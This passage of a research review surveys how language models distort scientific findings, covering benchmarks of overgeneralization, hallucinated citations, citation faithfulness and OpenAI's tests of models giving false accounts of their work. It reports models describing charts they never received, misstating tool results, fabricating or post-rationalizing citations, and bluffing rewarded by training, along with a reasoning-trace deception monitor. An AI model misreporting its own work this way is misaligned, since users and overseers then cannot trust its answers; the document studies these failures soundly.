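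Instructions helped models preserve the certainty of findings. Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the meaning, then added an instruction not to hallucinate, and then one to preserve the level of certainty. With all three, the share of findings that changed in certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1% when models paraphrased them, and from 64.3% to 41.9% when models rewrote them as news. The instruction about certainty also removed most of the tilt toward stronger claims, leaving errors in both directions. Users would therefore do better to ask a model to preserve a specific property, such as certainty, than to ask for accuracy in general.

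### Is a broader sentence a mistake?

The main objection to the study, which Grawitch argues in the newsletter essay *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, is that it measures changes in wording rather than misleading claims. A summary can fail the test for drawing an inference that most readers of the paper would accept. Grawitch also considers the baselines too narrow, because abstracts in elite medical journals are short and cautious, NEJM Journal Watch is a specialized genre, and researchers routinely go further in their own discussion sections. On this view, people read summaries partly to learn what a finding means, so summaries need to make some generalizations.

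Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad claims are sometimes warranted and that generic statements can make science easier to follow. But they hold that someone who asks only for a summary of a text should get that text's conclusions. The original authors may also have chosen narrow wording because the evidence supported nothing broader. When a model broadens that wording, it overrides their judgment without the reader's knowledge.

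Spitale and Germani (2026) strengthen this reply in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* by arguing that the conditions under which a finding holds are part of the finding, so removing them produces a different claim. They express a summary's value as how much of the source a reader can reconstruct, multiplied by how usable the text is and divided by the attention it requires. Shortening a summary raises its value at first because it takes less attention to read. Below a certain length, the summary loses the conditions and becomes much less usable. That length depends on the reader. Someone deciding whether to open a paper needs little more than the direction of the result, while someone drafting a clinical guideline needs the population, the dose and the duration.

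Spitale and Germani's model is conceptual and includes no measurements, but it explains why the two sides don't address each other's concerns. Grawitch has in mind a reader who wants the gist, while Peters and Chin-Yee worry about a doctor who might prescribe based on the summary. Spitale and Germani also raise an objection that neither side considers, which is that many papers would go unread without an AI summary, and a slightly overstated summary may be better than no reading at all.

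In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026), an open-weight model, GPT-OSS 120B, rated how strongly articles in eight journals claimed their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. In six of the journals, the main result was claimed least strongly in the discussion. In the other two, which covered the humanities and social sciences, the three sections were about equal. This counts against Grawitch's claim that abstracts are unusually restrained. However, all eight journals came from one publisher, and a discussion with a carefully stated main result might still contain free speculation about something else.

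There is similar, though only suggestive, evidence from computer science. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts in AI evaluation extend a finding about particular models to "AI" as a whole. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging in machine-learning abstracts fell by 22.8% after researchers began using language models, which is consistent with the models removing hedges but doesn't prove it. If so, the abstracts that future studies use as a baseline may already contain the kind of overstatement those studies are trying to measure.

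This and the 88 out of 100 in Peters and Chin-Yee's own data suggest that Grawitch is right about the elite medical abstracts but wrong about abstracts in general. Nearly all of the measured overgeneralization comes from the medical abstracts, so the percentages are a poor guide to other fields. The overgeneralization still matters, because leaving out a dose or patient group can do the most harm in summaries of clinical trials.

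### How people and models read a generic

In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested whether wording affects belief. They showed 18 one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine to 432 people (192 laypeople and 240 with a graduate or professional degree). Each conclusion had three versions: a generic ("statins reduce the risk of..."), a past-tense version, and a hedged one with "might" or "the study suggests that". Participants rated on five-point scales how widely the conclusion applied, how credible it was, and how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it. The researchers also asked ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 the same questions in 50 chats each.

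Across people and models together, the past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than the generics on how widely they applied, and the hedged versions scored 0.30 points lower. So the changes in wording that Peters and Chin-Yee counted do affect how widely a finding seems to apply. Past-tense conclusions also seemed slightly more credible than generics, so a writer doesn't need to exaggerate to be believed.

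Psychologists rated the same generics 0.32 points lower than laypeople did on how widely they applied, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points lower. ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points higher than laypeople did, and DeepSeek 0.53 points higher. ChatGPT-5 also rated their credibility more than a point higher than laypeople did. A specialist may therefore write a generic expecting readers to infer its limits, but laypeople and chatbots will infer fewer of them than the specialist's colleagues would.

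In this study, laypeople rated past-tense conclusions as much more widely applicable than psychologists and biomedical researchers did. Peters and Chin-Yee had earlier suggested that developers could make chatbots report results in the past tense, but this may not protect laypeople, the readers who need it most.

One finding by Peters and colleagues supports Grawitch. They asked people and chatbots which wording would best report a significant result with a medium-sized effect. Of the people who chose one, 64% preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6% preferred the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic in 52% of its chats, while DeepSeek's choices mostly matched the people's. Yet the wording people preferred could count as an overgeneralization under the 2025 study's coding. One of that study's published examples is a Llama 3.3 summary stating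 that "the study suggests that enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" at preventing blood clots after joint replacement. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that many of the broad claims they counted contained such hedges. Excluding those claims would lower the count and bring it closer to what most readers would call exaggeration.

The ratings still don't show that anyone formed a false belief. The researchers say they could not fully distinguish believing a broad claim from recognizing that a sentence makes one. Participants also saw single sentences without the rest of the summary, which might have mentioned the sample. A direct test would give people either a paper's abstract or a model's summary of it, then ask which patients the treatment had been shown to help.

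### Newer models and other fields

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a rerun of Peters and Chin-Yee's coding on current models. Grawitch tried the three prompts on only one article, Peters and Chin-Yee's own study, with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that the broad claims did not reliably appear. Grawitch calls this anecdotal, and a test on one article can't show whether the problem has faded.

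The experiments by Belem and colleagues are the closest substitute, and they include models from the first half of 2026. The researchers took 397 single-sentence findings from several sciences and asked models to paraphrase them or rewrite them as if for *The New York Times*. Another model, which wasn't told which text was the original, judged whether one sounded more certain than the other. Even when asked only to paraphrase, five models, most of them small, changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the findings.

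Larger models still changed how certain findings sounded, but not always in the same direction. In the news task, Gemini 3.5 Flash made 49.9% of findings sound more certain and about 20% less certain. Claude Opus 4.7 made 31.7% sound more certain and 24% less certain. GPT-5.4 lowered certainty more often than it raised it, in about 31% of cases compared with 15.1%. Human-written news stories about the same findings changed the certainty in 23.9% of cases, but the researchers warn against treating this as a controlled comparison because journalists had other aims and more context.

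They also had the same five models summarize, paraphrase and simplify 500 whole abstracts from five disciplines in the social and life sciences, which makes this the best available evidence beyond medicine. The models raised the certainty of 11% to 23% of the claims that could be matched between abstract and output, and did so 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the most lopsided result, raising 21% of claims and lowering about 2%. Claude's good results in 2025 may therefore not apply to its later or smaller models, or to changes in certainty. The researchers regard these results as preliminary because they had checked the judging model against people only on single sentences.

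The researchers also asked models to simplify sentences from radiology reports for patients. Certainty changed in 12.5% to 26.8% of cases, less often than in the scientific tasks. But when models paraphrased such sentences repeatedly, the errors accumulated. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one round and 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round.

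In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) gave models from late 2026 a different kind of task, asking six systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-6-Astra, whether certain research questions had already been studied. Forty of the questions came from newly accepted papers that the models could not have seen in training and that Zyskind removed from their search results. The models often described an older paper as a near match, meaning it answered the question or differed from it in only one core part, such as the method or the setting. Of 43 such descriptions, 34 were wrong because the cited paper differed in several core parts or was even further off. When the same models later checked those papers one by one, with the full text where it was available, they rejected 31 of the 34 descriptions.

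## Tests of research questions answered with citations

When a user asks a research question without supplying a paper, the model has to choose its sources as well as describe them. Fan and colleagues released HALLUHARD in February 2026 to measure how often models get this wrong. The benchmark has 950 opening questions on law, medicine, programming and research, including 250 on research.

### From an abstract to a hallucination rate

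GPT-5-mini wrote the research questions from the abstracts of arXiv preprints, and domain experts reviewed the questions. All the preprints were from 2023 or earlier, so that the models would have seen them in training. Half had between 5 and 30 citations, and the other half had more than 1,000.

One HALLUHARD question is how survival analysis handles censored observations and takes explanatory variables into account. (Survival analysis is the statistics of how long it takes for an event such as death to happen, and an observation is censored if, for example, the patient left the study first.) The question doesn't name the preprint it was based on, and the model may cite any source. HALLUHARD therefore tests answers about a topic, and its error rates don't carry over directly to questions about one particular paper. This question is also textbook material. The main results don't show how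 much obscurity matters, because an obscure preprint can lead to an ordinary question and Fan and colleagues report one rate for both halves together.

Each conversation has three turns. The model answers the opening question, and then a second model, playing the user, reads the conversation and asks a follow-up, which it does twice. Every question ends with an instruction to support factual claims with inline citations. To limit the cost, the researchers ran 100 of the research questions and drew five claims at random from each answer. This gave at most 100 × 3 × 5 = 1,500 claims per model. A judge built on GPT-5-mini then searched for each cited source, read the full text where it could, and decided whether the reference was correct and whether the source supported the claim. A claim counts as hallucinated if it fails either check:

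hallucination rate = hallucinated claims / extracted claims that the judge could verify

Suppose an answer about amber glasses makes five claims. Three are accurate, one wrongly says that Marlow and Tan used wrist monitors, and one cites a nonexistent paper by Marlow and Weiss. The hallucination rate is 40%, and the two errors count equally.

The formula leaves out uncited claims and admissions of uncertainty. A model could therefore keep its rate low by citing only papers it can recall accurately and expressing uncertainty about the rest. But the instruction to cite makes this harder, because a model without web access has to produce every reference from memory. Someone who asks the same questions without requesting citations would probably see fewer invented references, though not necessarily fewer false claims.

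A failed claim may still be true. A correct statement fails if it cites the wrong paper, and a sentence with three details fails if the paper supports only two of them. In one case, the judge rejected a reference because it gave an article's last page as 644 instead of 645.

The two postgraduates spent ten hours on ten answers to check the judge. The judge's decisions matched theirs on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of decisions about content, while the postgraduates agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content decisions. Most disputes about content were over how closely a claim must follow the source's wording, and the judge was sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient. The judge is therefore good enough for comparing rates that are far apart but unreliable for ranking models that differ by a few points.

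### Answers from memory

Fan and colleagues ran 15 model configurations on the research questions without web search. The share of claims with hallucinations ranged from 75.3% for GPT-5.2-thinking to 96.9% for GPT-5-nano. Larger models hallucinated less than smaller ones from the same family. The rate was 92.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 87.3% for Sonnet 4.5 and 84.0% for Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 84.1%, nearly the same as Opus 4.5's.

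Changing the temperature made almost no difference. Opus 4.5 had a rate of 84.0% at temperature 0 and 82.2% at temperature 1. This task, where the model doesn't have the text, therefore doesn't support Peters and Chin-Yee's recommendation to use temperature 0 for summaries.

Content-grounding failures were far more common than reference failures for every model. Fan and colleagues suggest that titles appear in the training data far more often than the details inside papers do, which fits the theory of Kalai and colleagues.

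In a side experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about a paper's authors, their institution, the year, the journal or the DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication). Fifty questions concerned obscure but real papers with fewer than 50 citations, such as one with six citations about people who donate plasma after recovering from COVID-19. Another fifty concerned titles the researchers invented, such as "Nonlinear Topological Modes in Thermoelastic Metamaterials".

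Models tended to abstain when asked about invented papers and artworks, and to give wrong answers about real but obscure ones. Fan and colleagues explain that an invented title has no consistent trace in the training data, while an obscure paper has a faint one. That trace gives a guess some chance of being right. It may also switch off the default refusal that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

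If a chatbot declines a test question about a paper that doesn't exist, that is weak evidence about how it will handle a real paper that few people have cited. However, the experiment's questions covered only bibliographic details, not findings or methods, and the short format led to many more abstentions than the long cited answers did.

#### Later turns and more reasoning

The hallucination rate rose over the three turns of a conversation for research, legal and medical questions, but fell for programming questions. Fan and colleagues think models build on their own earlier mistakes, because a model takes the whole conversation as input for each new answer. As evidence, the researchers counted how many incorrect references from the first answers to research questions reappeared in later answers. GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of 166 (about 20%), and Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (about 4%).

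Those shares look too small to explain the whole rise, at least for Opus, although a wrong reference could mislead a model without reappearing. Another explanation is that the follow-up questions are harder, because they naturally ask for more detail and models fail most often on details. The programming results are consistent with this. Fan and colleagues attribute the fall there to conversations that narrow from "build X" to "fix this function", which leaves less room for invention. Asking a model the same follow-up questions in a fresh conversation would separate the two explanations.

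The findings on reasoning effort come from legal questions only. GPT-5.2's hallucination rate on these questions was 46.4% with reasoning switched off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Its rate was therefore much lower with some reasoning than with none, but further effort had no consistent effect. Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every level.

For research questions, HALLUHARD only allows a comparison between a model with reasoning off and the same model at its default effort. Hallucination rates fell from 79.4% to 75.3% for GPT-5.2, from 91.1% to 87.3% for GPT-5, and from 90.1% to 88.6% for DeepSeek's V3.2. Switching GPT-5.2 from no reasoning to medium effort cut its rate by about 4 points in research, compared with about 13 in law. The larger drop in law is not evidence that reasoning sharply reduces hallucination about papers. Reasoning may help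 a model detect its own uncertainty, but it can't recover the contents of a methods section that the model never learned.

In the side experiment, GPT-5.2 did abstain significantly more often with reasoning on, especially about obscure items. DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend.

### What web search repaired

Only two of the models also answered the research questions with web search. The open-weight models had no built-in search, and the judge couldn't open the links that Gemini returned. The table gives the percentage of claims that failed in each way.

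| Model | Hallucinated | Reference failure | Content-grounding failure | Correct reference, unsupported content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0 | 38.6 | 83.9 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 29.6 | 7.0 | 29.5 | 22.6 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 75.3 | 28.1 | 73.8 | 47.2 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 52.6 | 6.4 | 51.6 | 46.2 |

The two kinds of failure overlap almost completely because a paper that doesn't exist can't support a claim. This is a rule in the judge's published instructions, which are for legal questions, and Fan and colleagues describe the research version as similar. The content column therefore includes both invented papers and real papers that the model misdescribed. The last column separates them by subtracting the reference failures from all hallucinated claims.

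Search halved the share of Opus's claims that misdescribed a correctly cited source, from 45.4% to 22.6%. For GPT-5.2-thinking, that share fell only from 47.2% to 46.2%, so nearly all of that model's improvement came from fewer bad references.

Search still improved GPT's accuracy about content. With search, 93.6% of its claims had a correct reference, up from 71.9%. Among claims with a correct reference, the share with unsupported content fell from about 66% to 49% for GPT and from about 74% to 24% for Opus. A user who clicks on a reference from GPT-5.2-thinking with search will therefore nearly always find a real source, but about half the time that source won't fully support the claim.

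Search corrects references more easily than descriptions of methods, because a page of results contains most of what a reference needs, such as the title, the authors and a link. To describe the methods correctly, the model has to read the paper, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links. The judge could download and read the PDFs, so it could catch details that a model had guessed after seeing only an abstract.

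Fan and colleagues think the two models differ in content-grounding failures probably because Claude cited many more encyclopedic sources than GPT, which more often retrieved research papers. An encyclopedia article is an ordinary web page that a model can read in full, so claims about it are easier to get right. Opus's 29.6% may therefore reflect easier sources rather than better reading, and it shouldn't be taken as the rate at which Opus misdescribes research papers. An answer built on encyclopedias may also be accurate without telling the user what the research literature contains.

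Search also does not help with every subject. On medical guidelines, it cut both models' rates by about as much as on research questions or slightly more, but on legal questions, GPT-5.2-thinking's rate rose from 33.5% to 35.6% with search. The often-quoted figure of about 30% for Opus 4.5 with search is an average over all four subjects, though it is close to the model's rate on research questions. Both models date from late 2025, so models from late 2026 may have lower rates.

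### Searching the papers themselves

If models misdescribe papers because search gives them web pages and fragments, one remedy is to let them search a library of papers. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built OpenScholar to do this, released it in November 2024 and published the results in *Nature* in February 2026. Akari Asai, who led the work, said that an early version built on Google's search data sometimes cited less relevant papers, relied on a single paper or pulled from a random blog post.

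*Scientific literature synthesis with retrieval-augmented language models* (Asai, 2024) describes a system that draws on a library of more than 45 million open-access papers, split into about 250 million passages. For each passage, the system stores an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A retriever finds passages with embeddings close to that of the question, and a reranker puts the most relevant ones first. A language model then writes a draft that cites these passages. The standard version uses Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model that the team trained further for this task.

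The model then checks its draft by writing feedback in plain language about what the answer lacks. It retrieves more papers and revises the answer, and it can repeat these steps several times. For a question about amber glasses, the feedback might be that the draft covers nurses but not factory workers, and the model would then search for studies of factory workers and add what it found. This process helps most with gaps in coverage and missing citations. It's less clear that it would catch a misread passage, since the same model wrote the draft and the feedback.

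The library contains fewer than six passages per paper on average, which suggests that many papers are only partly included, perhaps as an abstract. It also leaves out paywalled papers entirely, and Asai acknowledges that this can seriously weaken answers in fields where such papers are common.

#### How often the comparison model invented its sources

The team tested OpenScholar on its own benchmark, ScholarQABench, which has about 3,000 questions from experts in computer science, physics, biomedicine and neuroscience. The University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026) reports the most often quoted result, that GPT-4o fabricated 78–90% of its research citations. Asai's earlier account puts the figure above 90% for GPT-4o on biomedical questions, and at 80–95% for GPT-4o and other models when inaccurate citations are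 counted along with nonexistent ones.

The 78–90% figures describe a model from 2024 that answered from memory, so they aren't a good estimate of the rate for current chatbots. In HALLUHARD, the reference failure rates without search were 28.1% for GPT-5.2-thinking and 38.6% for Opus 4.5, and these include real papers that the judge failed over details such as page numbers. HALLUHARD used different questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but models had very likely become much better at recalling real references by the end of 2025.

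Asai writes that OpenScholar's small model remains grounded in real papers "by construction", because it retrieves them before it writes. But according to the same page, the system may still cite papers from memory, and some of these might not exist. In one example, an answer cited "Si et al.", a paper the system had never retrieved. Such citations are easy to spot in the public demo because they have no link.

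The citation scores also leave a lot of room for error. The team measured citation F1, which combines two shares. Recall (R) is the share of statements that have enough support from their citations, and precision (P) is the share of citations that really do support their statement:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If 60% of statements had enough support but only 30% of citations were relevant, F1 would be 40 on a scale of 0 to 100. On the 100 computer science questions, GPT-4o alone scored 0.1. When the team connected it to OpenScholar's library and feedback loop, its score rose to 39.5. That is a large improvement, but still far from answers in which every citation supports its statement. F1 also drops when a statement has no citation, whereas HALLUHARD ignores uncited statements, so the two benchmarks' scores aren't comparable. In both, though, giving a model access to sources did much more to ensure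 that its references existed than that they supported the text.

According to the University of Washington, OpenScholar cited sources as accurately as human experts did. That is a realistic standard, though both may have cited some sources incorrectly. The score also doesn't reflect some faults. Asai notes that the system may credit a method to a paper that only mentions it instead of the one that introduced it. A reader who checks the citation would find the method described there and might never learn who invented it.

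#### What the scientists preferred

Sixteen scientists compared the systems' answers with answers written by experts, who had spent about an hour on each. They preferred OpenScholar's small model to the expert 51% of the time, which is effectively a tie. With GPT-4o in the same pipeline, the figure was 70%, and with GPT-4o alone it was 32%. (Asai's 2024 account had 20 experts and gave 70% for both versions of OpenScholar together.)

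Part of the advantage came from length. The two OpenScholar versions wrote 1,447 and 706 words on average, compared with 424 for the experts, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*. The researchers attribute the preference mainly to greater breadth and depth of information. An expert given more than an hour, or told to write 1,000 words, might have covered as much.

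The result for GPT-4o alone is more troubling. Scientists chose its answers over an expert's in 32% of comparisons, even though it invented most of its citations when the team tested them. They were judging whole answers on qualities such as coverage and usefulness, and a fluent answer can do well on both even if its references don't exist.

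## Experiments on invented reasons and justifications

A model can credit a paper's authors with a reason they never gave, such as the body-clock explanation for Marlow and Tan's four weeks. It can also cite a source it didn't use or give a false account of its own work. Researchers have tested for each of these errors in different ways, and the evidence is thinnest for invented reasons credited to authors.

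### Reasons credited to a paper's authors

A direct test would be to give a model a paper and ask why the authors made a choice they never explained, such as Marlow and Tan's choice of four weeks. The correct reply is that the paper gives no reason. Two studies from 2026 offer less direct evidence.

*SCIPATHS* (Chamoun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can work out what a research contribution depended on. The model received a short description of a contribution, such as a new dataset, from a machine-learning paper, but not the paper itself. It had to list the earlier methods, data and ideas that made the contribution possible and explain why each was necessary. Five machine-learning researchers with access to the papers had already written their own lists and reasons.

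When a model named the same item as the experts, Chamoun and colleagues compared the model's reason with the experts'. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same reason in 130 of 173 cases (75.1%), and GPT-5.4 did so in 106 of 154 (68.8%). Most of the two models' other reasons were partly right but missed a constraint or a causal link. Only four of Gemini's and five of GPT-5.4's were different reasons altogether. The small open-weight model Gemma-4-E4B-it gave the same reason as the experts in 23 of 52 cases (44.2%).

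These percentages cover only the items the models got right. Gemini proposed about five items for each of the 212 test contributions, or roughly 1,100 in total, so only about 12% of its proposals matched the experts in both the item and the reason. Chamoun and colleagues didn't score the model's reasons for needing items that no expert had listed. Some of those proposals may have been sound, since experts can break down the same contribution in different ways. Both models' overall scores for naming items also roughly doubled under a more lenient judge.

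The experts' reasons also differ from those in the body-clock example. They explain why a contribution could not have existed without something, which a knowledgeable reader can often infer. Similarly, anyone who understands experiments can explain why Marlow and Tan needed a group with clear glasses. But that understanding doesn't reveal why the trial lasted four weeks, because they may have stopped when the money ran out. A model that is good at inferring what a study needed can use the same skill to invent a convincing motive.

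#### Writing up an impossible discovery

The other study, *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026), suggests that models often accept a false premise when a user asks them to build on it. The researchers told a panel of models that the gravitational-wave observatory LIGO had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10 solar masses, and asked them to write up the finding for a physics journal.

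No such finding is possible, because a neutron star can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses and the signal from such a heavy black hole would be too low in frequency for LIGO to identify. Only one or two of the models pointed out the problem with the neutron star, and none pointed out the problem with detection.

The same weakness could lead models to invent reasons when asked about papers. If a user asks why Marlow and Tan chose wrist monitors over diaries, a model that accepts the premise has to make up a reason, because the nurses kept diaries. But Collins and colleagues mention the test only in passing. They don't name the models, give exact counts or describe what the write-ups contained, and they concede that spotting the problems takes expertise. The prompt also asked for a write-up rather than an opinion, so some models might have objected if asked whether the finding was plausible.

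In their main experiment, Collins and colleagues set up two custom versions of ChatGPT 5.1. They gave each one ten papers from viXra, an archive of alternative science, and told it to treat them as authoritative. Two physicists then marked answers about gravitational waves out of ten. Ordinary ChatGPT 5.1 scored between 6 and 10 on every question, and the altered version scored between 0 and 2. The altered version's explanations were bad physics, but they came largely from the viXra papers, so comparing them with their sources would not expose the problem.

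### Citations that follow planted words

Some systems are designed to write an answer first and then search for a document that supports it. Wallat and colleagues point out that a citation added this way can't reflect how the model produced the answer. Other systems retrieve passages first and have the model cite them as it writes, so their citations can be faithful.

The planted-words test checks whether a citation moves when it shouldn't. Khan and Bhuyan used a version with three steps, and one of their real cases shows how it works:

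1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and ends each sentence with one citation. Asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, it named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him.
2. The experimenters copy four consecutive words from the answer and add them to a passage that the model didn't cite. In this case, they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon.
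3. The model answers the question again with everything else unchanged. It named Ledger again, but this time it cited the cartoon.

The article about Ledger was still available and still supported the answer. If the first citation had shown where the answer came from, four words at the end of another passage should not have changed the citation.

#### From 57% to one in seven

Wallat and colleagues' original test used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model, and real users' questions that Wikipedia can answer. Their 57% rate is for relevant documents that the model had not cited before. The rate was 55% for documents it had already cited for something else.

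Both rates cover only 63% to 70% of the answers. The model doesn't always use the same wording twice, and Wallat and colleagues counted only the answers in which the copied phrase reappeared. If none of the excluded answers had a misplaced citation, the 57% would be 36% to 40% of all answers.

Khan and Bhuyan counted every case, and they also asked how often the model would have cited the passage without the planted words. Subtracting that control rate leaves the effect of the planting:

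effect of planting = citation rate with planted words − citation rate without them

The table shows the effect for passages that the model had retrieved but not cited. The baseline is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. The other three models are search agents that different teams trained from it.

| Question set | Baseline | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
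| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan's figure of one in seven fits the baseline's results on two of the three Wikipedia sets, but on the third, QAMPARI, the rate is closer to one in eleven.

Subtracting the control rate does not explain why these rates are so far below 57%, because the control rate is zero. In this version of the test, removing the planted words restores the original input exactly. The researchers had set the model to always choose the most probable token, so it repeats its original answer, which did not cite the passage.

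A more likely explanation is the number of citations each model could use. Khan and Bhuyan required exactly one per sentence, so the altered passage could be cited only in place of the original source. Command R+ could cite several documents for one phrase, so it could add the altered document and keep the correct one. The models also differed greatly in size and training, and neither study separates these possible causes.

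#### A rate of 79% to 90% that measured nothing

The control matters much more when the experimenters plant words in a passage that the answer already cites for another sentence. Khan and Bhuyan first counted how often the new answer cited that passage anywhere. The rate was between 79% and 90%, which without the control would look like very strong evidence of unfaithful citation.

Suppose a model writes that amber lenses added 24 minutes of sleep and cites passage 1, then writes that night workers sleep less than day workers and cites passage 2. Experimenters then copy words about the lenses into passage 2 and ask the question again. The new answer will probably cite passage 2 regardless of the added words, because passage 2 is still the source for the sentence about night workers.

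Without planted words, the models cited these passages in 100% of cases, because the experimenters had selected only passages that the models cited. Planting words lowered the rate by 10 to 21 percentage points. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations on the sentence whose words they had copied, the effect was 11% to 20%, and only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate. Wallat and colleagues' 55% should be less vulnerable to this error, because they looked for citations attached to the copied phrase.

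#### What a moved citation means

Both studies interpret a moved citation as post-rationalization, but Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model citing the cartoon summary after the words are added could simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages. The summary already mentions the Joker, so a lenient reader might accept it as support after the addition. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how many cases fit this reading. Abbas and colleagues avoid the problem by changing a fact in the text and checking whether the answer changes too, which doesn't depend on where the model puts the citation.

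Neither study measured how often everyday citations are unfaithful, and the questions were about general topics such as films or penguins, not research papers. The baseline's rate was three to five times as high on Wikipedia as on the web pages in RAGTruth, so neither figure is a safe estimate for papers. Papers on the same topic share a lot of vocabulary, which might make citations shift more easily from one paper to another, but this would need to be tested separately.

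#### Rewarding the right answer

The three search agents had been trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model when an automatic check finds its final answer correct. In citation quality, Search-R1 and ReSearch did not differ significantly from the baseline on any question set. R-Search was worse on all four, but the difference was significant only on RAGTruth, at 3 points. The training might have been expected to improve citations, since a model that reads its sources carefully should answer better.

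Khan and Bhuyan's explanation is that the reward doesn't depend on the citation, so an agent that answers correctly gets the same reward whether it cites the right passage or the wrong one. They propose running the planted-words test during training and penalizing the model whenever its citation follows the planted words.

The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 points, so it could have missed a smaller improvement. Khan and Bhuyan also turned off the agents' own searching and gave every model the same passages. This made the comparison fair, but the experiment did not test whether the agents cite more faithfully when they choose what to read.

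### Claims about figures and pages the model never saw

Developers have tested more directly whether models give false accounts of their own work, because they can control what a model receives. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, counts an answer as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, whether or not there was any intent to mislead. An answer that describes a chart the model never received would therefore count as deceptive.

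One test used CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from arXiv papers, with all the images removed. The honest reply is that there is no chart. OpenAI's o3 gave deceptive answers in 87% of cases, compared with 9% for its successor, gpt-5-thinking. In another test, the models had to browse the web with broken tools, and the deception rate was 61% for o3 and 11% for gpt-5-thinking. Users create much the same situation when they upload a paper whose figures fail to load or send a link that returns an error.

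OpenAI attributes some of this behavior to reinforcement learning. If the grading system can't distinguish a bluff from real work, a successful bluff receives a high reward. To counter this, OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks it could not complete and rewarded it for saying so. In some of these training tasks, tools were disabled or returned error codes. Others lacked something essential, such as the image a question was about, and some were impossible coding tasks.

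The tests with the largest improvements closely resemble this training. On AbstentionBench, a public set that includes unanswerable questions and questions with false premises, the model's rate of correct abstention rose only from 44% to 53%. The model therefore seems to have learned to recognize missing images and broken tools much better than it learned to admit ignorance in general. A question about Marlow and Tan's motives is more like those in AbstentionBench, because nothing is visibly missing from the input.

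#### Results for later models

The improvement on missing figures didn't last. The table adds results from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2. The last column gives the share of answers in ordinary use that an automatic monitor flagged as deceptive.

| Model | Missing figures | Broken browsing tools | Coding tasks | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87% | 61% | 47% | 4.8% |
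| gpt-5-thinking | 9% | 11% | 17% | 2.1% |
| gpt-5.1-thinking | 34% | 9% | 18% | 7.7% |
| gpt-5.2-thinking | 54%, or 89% with strict format rules | 9% | 26% | 1.6% |

The jump from 9% to 34% may partly reflect a change in scoring. For the first two models, OpenAI counted answers that it classified as deceptive, and for the last two it counted any attempt to answer. This change doesn't explain the rise from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, because OpenAI gave both models the same test.

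OpenAI found that strict rules about the answer's format were partly responsible for the increase. Some prompts told the model to output only an integer, which left no room to mention that the chart was missing, and GPT-5.2 produced a number. But the format explains only some of the increase, because under lenient rules the rate still rose from 34% for GPT-5.1 to 54% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.1's rate was also 34% under strict rules, which shows that strict rules don't have to make a model less honest. Someone who wants a single number from a paper can reduce the risk by also allowing "not available" as an answer.

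With broken tools, the rate did not similarly rise again and was about 9% for both later models. Progress on one kind of missing input is therefore weak evidence of progress on another, even within one company's models.

#### Monitoring ordinary conversations

The rates for ordinary use are much lower because most conversations don't involve missing charts or broken tools. OpenAI estimated these rates with a monitor that checked the models' reasoning traces, the text they write before answering, and flagged conversations in which the answer misrepresented the reasoning or the work. On a labeled test set, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive conversations. The flagged behavior ranged from minor to serious. For GPT-5.2, it included fabricated citations and false statements about what a tool had returned.

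gpt-5-thinking did worse than o3 in one category, more often leaving out citations that its instructions required. OpenAI notes that many of these cases had no relevant source to cite, so leaving out the citation may have been more honest.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a pre-release check in which the new model rewrote the final replies in conversations representative of recent use. Among other behaviors, OpenAI looked for the use of a calculator tool to avoid giving citations, which it had seen in GPT-5.1. OpenAI concluded that the release was unlikely to cause a very significant increase in deceptive behavior.

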